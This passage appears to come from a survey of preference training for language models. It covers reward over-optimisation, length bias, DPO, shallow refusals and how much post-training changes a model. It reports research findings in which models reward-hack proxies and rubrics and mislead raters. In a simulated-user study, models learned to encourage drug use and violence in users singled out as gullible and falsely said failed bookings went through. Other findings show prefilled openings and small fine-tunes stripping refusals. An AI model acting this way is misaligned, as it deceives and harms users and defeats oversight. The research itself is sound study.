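### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues found a clearer drawback. They generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in wording and meaning. The PPO model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's on both measures. A third measure, which counted how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no real difference. The PPO model also gave somewhat more similar summaries of different posts. Best-of-16, which also uses a reward model, did not, so the reward model cannot be the only cause. They saw no meaningful difference on general instructions, perhaps because their measures worked poorly on long answers.

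In theory, a larger β should preserve variety by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model. When Kirk and colleagues increased β, however, the summaries became both worse and less varied. The PPO run evidently departed from the ideal solution, and they did not establish why.

Anthropic also noticed that its models' answers narrowed during RLHF, and collected comparisons from several versions of the model at once to compensate. Later studies find the same loss of variety in other model families but differ on when it happens. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the line that reasons at length before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety, probably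 because its examples came from only two models. In the other line, SFT removed 38%, and the sharpest drop came during DPO. Both lines ended with about the same variety.

The second line started from the first line's SFT model, so training on new examples restored some of the variety that the old examples had removed. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased variety. This counts against the common view that preference training is always to blame for lost variety. Studies may also disagree partly because they measure different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the model's next-token probabilities from variety in its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

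The loss of variety is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, for some models and datasets, answers were more varied than the human data they were meant to match.

### Do raters prefer the familiar?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the loss of diversity to the raters. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar, and the paper reports the same bias in preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse*, raters show this bias even when two answers are equally correct, tending to choose the one to which a base model gives the higher probability.

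The ideal solution shows why even a slight bias of this kind could matter. Suppose that an answer's score is its quality, q(y), plus a bonus for familiarity, α × log π_ref(y). Substituting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives:

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers 75% and 25% of the time. Without the bonus, the ideal policy keeps that split. With α equal to β, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 90% to 10%. With α five times as large as β, the more familiar answer appears 99.9% of the time. More preference data would not correct this, because the reward model would learn the bias more accurately.

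This explains how preference training can narrow a model's answers even when the reward model fits the raters perfectly, but it doesn't explain the losses during SFT. Those can come from the training examples themselves. For example, *Character-Name Concentration* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

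Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead adds a reward for novelty during training. On small Gemma and Llama models, this produced more varied answers than ordinary RLHF, and GPT-4 rated them higher. At that scale, at least, a developer does not have to give up variety to get answers that score well.

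### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, but a preference reward has no such property. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. If raters can't tell which is right and the reward model scores the first 0.1 higher because it is more familiar, the ideal policy at β = 0.02 gives that answer 99.7% of the time, even though it is still right only 70% of the time.

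The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the pretrained model gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct, and post-training made the match noticeably worse. The comparison covers a single model and measures the effect of post-training as a whole, not RLHF alone.

The InstructGPT tests suggest that SFT can also make a model overconfident. Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention, and measured how evenly each model split its probability between the two, from 0 (certainty) to 1 (an even split). GPT-3 scored 0.41, the SFT model 0.24 and the PPO model 0.33, while mixing pretraining text into PPO training brought the score back to 0.41. The pairs have no right answer, so the scores measure only how strongly each model favours one sentence over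 the other.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of calls returned the same one, although the models could correctly describe the even split in words. In some cases, the most likely option was over a million times as likely as the alternative. The paper attributes this mismatch to instruction tuning in general and does not single out the preference stage.

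The confidence a model expresses in words depends on what raters reward. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found language models reluctant to express uncertainty. InstructGPT, by contrast, often hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility. When prompted to decline unless certain, the PPO model gave true but uninformative answers to half of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with about a third for GPT-3.

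### Moving preferences into pretraining

Developers could try to prevent a model from learning bad habits from web text, instead of correcting them at the end. Ouyang and colleagues cite an early attempt from 2021, in which Ngo and others removed documents that a language model associated with a list of harmful phrases. Models trained on the remaining text wrote less harmful text and were slightly worse at predicting language.

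*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a 2023 paper by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, tested the use of feedback during pretraining. Korbak's team used automatic tools to score the pretraining text for toxicity, personal information or badly formatted code. The best of the five methods they tried kept all the text but labelled each piece as good or bad, so that the model learned from both kinds and could later be prompted for the good kind. This reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and largely preserved the model's skills. It also worked much better than applying the same feedback after normal pretraining. But the models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the method used to apply feedback after pretraining was not classic RLHF.

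In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested a broader kind of behaviour by adding documents about AI systems to the pretraining text of larger models. Stories of AI behaving badly made the models more likely to choose harmful actions in test scenarios, and stories of AI behaving well made them less likely to. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them, so two models with the same post-training can still behave differently because of their pretraining text.

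These methods suit behaviour that a program can recognise in a document or that a developer can describe in one. Labelling web text for whether an answer suits a particular user's request is much harder, because most web text does not answer a request. It makes sense to leave that judgement to a later stage, but the experiments give no reason to wait until then to address toxicity or leaked personal data.

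## Experiments that optimise hard against a learned reward

Comparing two finished models shows the effect of one amount of preference training. To see the effect of further training, researchers have to judge answers at many points along the way, and paying people for every round would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

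### A large reward model stands in for people

The team took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy for the proxy's score, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. They turned the KL penalty off in most PPO runs.

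The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting policy averages 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constant a reflects how fast answers improve at first, and b how quickly the gains shrink. The team fitted both separately for each method. (Their paper writes them as α and β, but b is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.)

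For best-of-n, the distance depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Stiennon and colleagues had already used this formula in 2020. It can be derived by giving each answer a rank u, from 0 for the lowest possible score to 1 for the highest. An answer wins only if the other n − 1 all rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the winning answers. The factor n contributes log n, and uⁿ⁻¹ contributes −(n − 1)/n, because log u averages −1/n among winners. The total is 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

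With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve is R = d − 0.25d². It peaks at d = 2, where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero. The gold score there is 1, at a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 answers per prompt. The score is already 0.90 at best-of-16, and it falls back to 0.66 by best-of-60,000. In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

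Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the start, where it implies infinitely steep improvement. PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a KL distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

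Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. In Nvidia's later work on Nemotron 3 Ultra, however, larger policies were better at exploiting the reward model. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so their result on policy size is weak evidence about today's models.

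### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Picking answers with higher scores then still raises quality, by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to larger errors on answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

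One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 described a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, even though a sponge is the standard answer to the riddle. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it doesn't capture errors in the gold model's own scoring.

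However, the same rise and fall also appears when people judge the output. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a range of KL penalties and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's predictions eventually became negatively correlated with the raters' choices. The worst summaries turned nearly every post into a complaint in the same odd dialect. One described a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and another said a tenant's landlord "stubbornly postponees" mending the fridge. Most ended by begging for help. A reward model preference may help explain these endings. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller of the team's final reward models usually preferred a summary with "What should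 I do?" added to the end.

### Answers that grow longer without improving

Length is the best-documented example of such a shortcut. When people edited summaries to make them better and shorter, Stiennon's larger reward model scored the edited version higher only about 65% of the time, while human raters preferred it 76% of the time.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's gain came from answer length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets, grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands, and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. They also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding answers only for being close to a target length. A panel of language models judged the results.

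| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, normal reward | Win rate over SFT, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions, human labels) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions, upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations, synthetic labels) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

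The 2% is a rough figure, because few WebGPT answers before and after PPO were of similar length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the share was 15%. A preference for long answers among the judges does not alone explain the length reward's wins. On WebGPT its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as long as normal PPO's, and picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy added more description instead. Without the penalty, the length reward's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

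Attempts to correct the length bias had mixed results. Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT cut the average answer to 120 tokens, but these answers won only 45% of comparisons with normal PPO. Rescaling the rewards during training did better, with answers that averaged 128 tokens and won 49%. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped the policy from learning on two of the three datasets. Balancing the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the WebGPT reward model's preference for length, but its accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned very little from those labels apart from length.

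DPO lengthens answers too. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used Anthropic's dialogue data, where preferred answers average 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, and Stiennon's summaries, where the difference is 38 to 35. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Park and colleagues' correction adds a term to the loss for each pair:

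loss = −log σ( m + c × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer) )

m is the usual DPO difference between the two answers, and c sets the strength of the correction. When c is 0.01 and training has just begun, so that m is 0, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer gives the update a weight of 0.38 instead of the usual 0.50, because length already accounts for part of the preference. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. At the same β, the correction shortened answers without significantly changing how often GPT-4 preferred them. The corrected models had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models whose answers were equally short because of a larger β. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the loss in a different way and reports answers 10–40% shorter, with better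 performance.

### DPO over-optimises without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that correcting for length does not prevent over-optimisation. They trained summarisation models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare their summaries with those in the dataset. As models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, much as in Gao's experiments, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. With a small β, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

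DPO has no reward model to exploit, but its loss constrains only the relative probability of the two answers in each pair and doesn't directly limit the probability of other answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the policy gives those two answers equal probability. The policy can give each a probability of one half, or it can give both almost none and put nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, the team saw DPO, IPO and SLiC all move probability to unrated sequences.

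### Training on simulated users

In these experiments, wrong scores came from unintended errors in the reward model. When users give the feedback, the policy can also gain approval by influencing them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with users simulated by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels for its latest conversations.

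The 128,000 opening situations were of four kinds. Users wanted support for a harmful habit, wondered whether to try something harmful, asked political questions, or wanted to book a ticket through a tool that always failed. At first, the team made every simulated user open to manipulation. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence and agreeing with extreme political views. It also told users, who couldn't check, that failed bookings had gone through. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

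The team then made most users in the therapy-like conversations sensible. Only the others, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes didn't imply that they were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

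So few users are enough because the ideal RLHF solution sets the answer to each prompt separately. Disapproval from 98% of users therefore doesn't affect what the model should tell the other 2%, provided that the prompt reveals which kind of user is asking. With paid raters, the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who also write the conversation, as Anthropic's did.

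They tried two remedies. The first was to mix in safety data, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original. The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of its four versions was consistently the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

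Williams and colleagues decided which harmful answers their simulated users would approve of, so their experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. They concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic, because users who followed the harmful advice always had a good experience. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, since training on longer ones was unstable, and a language model did most of the judging. The experiment does show that if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, a fairly weak training method is enough to find those answers. A study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, found that RLHF models misled real raters on factual and coding questions.

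### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, the standard defence, adds little to stopping early. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. A developer who doesn't know where the gold score peaks also has no sure way to choose β, the weight of the penalty.

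Ensembles are meant to detect answers that a single reward model can't judge. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and data order. Where they disagree, at least some must be wrong. The reward can then be their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, either rule prevented over-optimisation and raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, preventing over-optimisation also required a KL penalty with a β of 0.01. Without an ensemble, it required a β of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reached similar gold scores with less compute by putting three scoring layers on one shared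 model. Neither design can correct an error that every member shares, which is also true of DeepSeek's voting judges.

More comparison data helps, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase added a little less than the one before. Their theory also implies that the safe KL divergence grows with log M. Ten times as many comparisons would then support about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many answers. They did not train any policies or use human labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted almost equally well.

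If fresh comparisons are collected between rounds, Gao's formula predicts that k rounds will give a gold score b × d × log k higher than a single round, provided each round covers a distance of d/k and a and b stay the same. Going from one round to two would add 0.69 × b × d, but going from three to four only 0.29 × b × d. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) broadly agree. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and the gains levelled off after about three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

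### Rubrics and judges that reason

The rubrics and reasoning judges that now often replace single-number reward models can be exploited too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this happening even with a careful judge. After a model had trained on medical questions, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared it with its starting version. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting version on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model had met the written criteria but become worse on qualities that the rubric left out.

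Researchers have proposed repairs at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in the rubric before training, *CARE* (2026) rewrites or adds criteria as the policy finds loopholes, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. The rubric in the medical example was missing a criterion. The first two methods address that fault more directly, because hiding criteria can't supply a missing one.

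A judge that reasons more is not necessarily harder to exploit, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but size seems to help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger judges and larger policies were both associated with higher gold ratings, though the experiment covered only 16 combinations, each run with one random seed.

### Do reward model benchmarks predict the result?

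Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark such as RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from new human prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues report that its scores correlate highly with performance in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,865 cases covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other skills, most of which require the reward model to pick one good answer out of four. Random guessing would get 25% on such cases, compared with 50% when choosing between two answers, which accounts for some of the drop.

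Benchmark scores are a reasonable way to rule out poor reward models, but they are a weaker guide to how hard a policy can safely train against a good one, because benchmark answers are fixed while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Stiennon's larger reward model agreed with raters on 70% of pairs written by an SFT model of its own size, but on only 62% of pairs from the RLHF model. Raters also agreed with one another less often on the second set, so those pairs were probably harder to judge, and exploitation may not explain the whole drop. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among DPO models of the same size, the accuracy of the policy's implied ranking had almost no relation to the quality of its answers. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, but their held-out pairs came from the same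 policy and the same gold model as the training data. A developer choosing a public reward model rarely has so close a match, and would learn more from a short training run with people judging the answers.

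## Tests of how deep the changes go

Preference training clearly changes the answers people see, but researchers disagree about how much else it changes. Some think it selects a manner of responding that the base model already had. Others think it alters what a model knows and values, and how it behaves in situations unlike its training.

### A style, a character or something more

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, named the first view the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes DPO and its relatives as often mainly reweighting behaviour already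 within the model's reach.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic say that to predict text by and about people, a model has to learn to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and robots in stories. In their account, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. In a shorter public account, Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that developers don't have to work to instil it. Marks and colleagues credit the persona selection idea to earlier writers and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

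The two views differ on whether training one behaviour should change others. A change of format should not, but a change of character could, because a character's traits tend to go together. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and others, who trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The model's responses in unrelated conversations then included statements about wanting to harm people. On the persona view, someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. When the training prompts asked for insecure code outright, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Persona selection agrees with LIMA that the material comes from pretraining, but it also predicts that a little training can change behaviour in very different situations.

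### What a thousand examples can do

To test their hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by training a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, using SFT alone. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Claude and 43% with GPT-4.

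Those figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. The commercial models were also built on different base models, and LIMA may have beaten DaVinci003 partly because of better pretraining. Since LIMA had no preference training, the experiment shows how far a developer can get without it, but not what it would have added. Safety was a weakness. LIMA was trained on only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and it answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

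Favourable judgements from crowd workers are also a poor measure of a model's ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the LIMA examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-trained models did far better on those tasks, so learning an assistant's format doesn't bring out everything a model could do. However, the task examples may have drawn out an existing ability rather than created a new one. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides of that question. One study found that models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text, while another found that small models apparently learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

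### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined where a tuned model departs from its base model. Llama-2-7b-chat, trained with both SFT and RLHF, generated answers to 1,000 requests. At each position, the base model was given the request and the answer so far, and ranked every possible next token. The tuned model's chosen token ranked first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%.

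The remaining tokens were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The two models tended to agree on names and facts, and they differed less as the answer went on. Two other pairs, in which the tuned model had only been through SFT, showed much the same pattern, so preference training isn't the only possible cause.

This method makes the base model look better than it is, because the base model always continues an opening that the tuned model wrote. On its own, a base model may repeat the question or invent more questions. Changing about eight tokens in a 100-token answer can also change its whole meaning, since a single "cannot" can turn instructions into a refusal.

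Lin and colleagues also tested base models without borrowed openings. They changed no parameters and gave the models a prompt with a general instruction and three example answers in a polished style. Prompted this way, the base version of Llama-2-70b matched or beat the chat version on their set of 1,000 requests. This result is better evidence for the superficial hypothesis than the token counts, at least for the helpfulness and tone of ordinary answers.

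### Refusals that depend on the opening

The effects of safety training are also concentrated at the start of an answer, with worse consequences. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. It began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers began the base model's answers with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety training therefore mainly had to make the model start a refusal, since the base model could already continue one.

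This shortcut works because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training makes the first token of a harmful answer a million times less likely, the whole answer becomes a million times less likely, even if every later token keeps its old probability. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between tuned and base models at each token position in harmful answers, and found it much higher in the first few tokens than later. A model trained this way looks safe in ordinary tests, but if it is given the start of a harmful answer, it often continues it.

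Neither SFT nor RLHF normally corrects this. People who write example answers for SFT don't begin with harmful advice and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, a policy that always opens with a refusal is never scored on what it would write after a different opening. The exact solution of the RLHF objective would not have this flaw, because it reweights the possible continuations of every opening, however unlikely, by their scores. It would therefore make a late refusal more likely whenever the reward model scored it above the alternatives. If Qi and colleagues are right about the cause, the shallowness comes from how the policy samples its answers during training.

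To supply the missing cases, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. This cut the share of harmful answers from 57.0% to 4.5% when the answer began with 40 tokens of harmful text. It helped less when an attacker added computer-optimised text to the request, where the share fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on general requests dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

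Preference training alone can also produce deeper changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains the model in stages. Summed over the first 128 tokens of unsafe answers, staged training suppressed the text about three times as strongly. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO.

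A model that keeps writing a harmful answer may already have some of the information it needs to stop and refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer grows longer, the model's internal states distinguish it more clearly from a harmless one. This signal is strong at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, which researchers insert partway through the answer, but weak at the words of the answer itself.

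### Losing the training later

Further training can remove refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues found that training on a small set of harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 1.8% to 81.6% in Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. Customers can also weaken a model by accident when they train it on harmless data. Llama's share of harmful answers rose to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries and 15.4% after training on database queries, but only 3.3% after training on mathematics problems. Gemma stayed below 3% on all three, so accidental damage varies widely between models.

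In the harmful case, the early tokens changed most, which suggested a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Qi and colleagues altered the SFT loss so that each token's update carries a weight:

weight = 2σ( βₜ × log(π_start(token)/π(token)) )

Here π_start is the model before the customer's training, and βₜ is a penalty strength that depends on the token's position t. The weight starts at 1. If training makes a token ten times as likely, the weight falls to 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens, where βₜ is 2, and learning nearly stops. From the sixth token on, where βₜ is 0.1, the weight falls only to 0.89. With this loss, the harmful examples took Llama to only 4.6%, and it learned to summarise conversations almost as well as before, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7. The defence only works for a company that runs the training itself, because anyone who downloads a model's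 parameters can choose a different loss.

### Inside the network

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how DPO changed the parameters of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each layer of the network contains 4,096 units. When the network's current state matches a unit's pattern, the unit adds a fixed vector to that state, which makes some words more likely. Some of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them while the model was writing reduced its average toxicity on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that the vector contributed to the toxic output.

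They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and toxicity fell to 0.208. The toxic vectors barely changed. Each set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after training, where 1 means the same direction. The training did change the input to the toxic units. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift that kept the network's state away from the patterns that activate those units. A small direct edit to the parameters brought toxicity back to 0.458 without making the text less fluent.

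Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's built-in KL penalty kept the changes small and spread out, but they did not test this. Their model was also far smaller than a modern chatbot and went straight from pretraining to DPO. Swear words are probably easier to trace to particular units than a habit such as misleading people.

Studies of larger models also find that post-training mostly reuses what the base model already has. Marks and colleagues cite a study of an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the network's internal states that separates helpful professional characters from others. This direction already exists in base models. In another study they cite, fewer than 1% of the identified features were specific to the post-trained model, and these often related to refusals or chat markers. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret with current tools, which would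 bias the evidence towards their theory.

In one experiment, post-training changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest view, that post-training changes only the Assistant's behaviour. The model was given an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a harmless task and a seriously harmful one, and it had to continue the user's text rather than answer it. In one version, it gave the outcome leading to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

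Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether language models' answers use the information in their internal states. He asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the internal states could tell the two apart for every model. The models' own answers mostly could not, and post-training lowered their sensitivity by an average of 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and negative values mean rating human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

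The developers of some of these models had released a version from each training stage, and in those models most of the loss came with SFT. The Swiss model Apertus's score for judging summaries of textbook chapters fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and then stayed near zero. OLMo 3 Instruct was an exception, as its answers about chat messages got worse only at the DPO stage. Post-training also fixed a weakness in several base models, which had judged the truth of negated statements badly even though their internal states contained the answer.

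Laubrock considers his results on how the text is represented largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the parameters responsible for the change were in the early layers for the authorship question and the middle layers for the negated statements, which is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training only adds style at the end.

### Opinions and sources

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined when models acquire the opinions they express. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at many points in training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had a large, early effect that depended on the training examples. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on real chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers by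 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on a synthetic dataset of instructions instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

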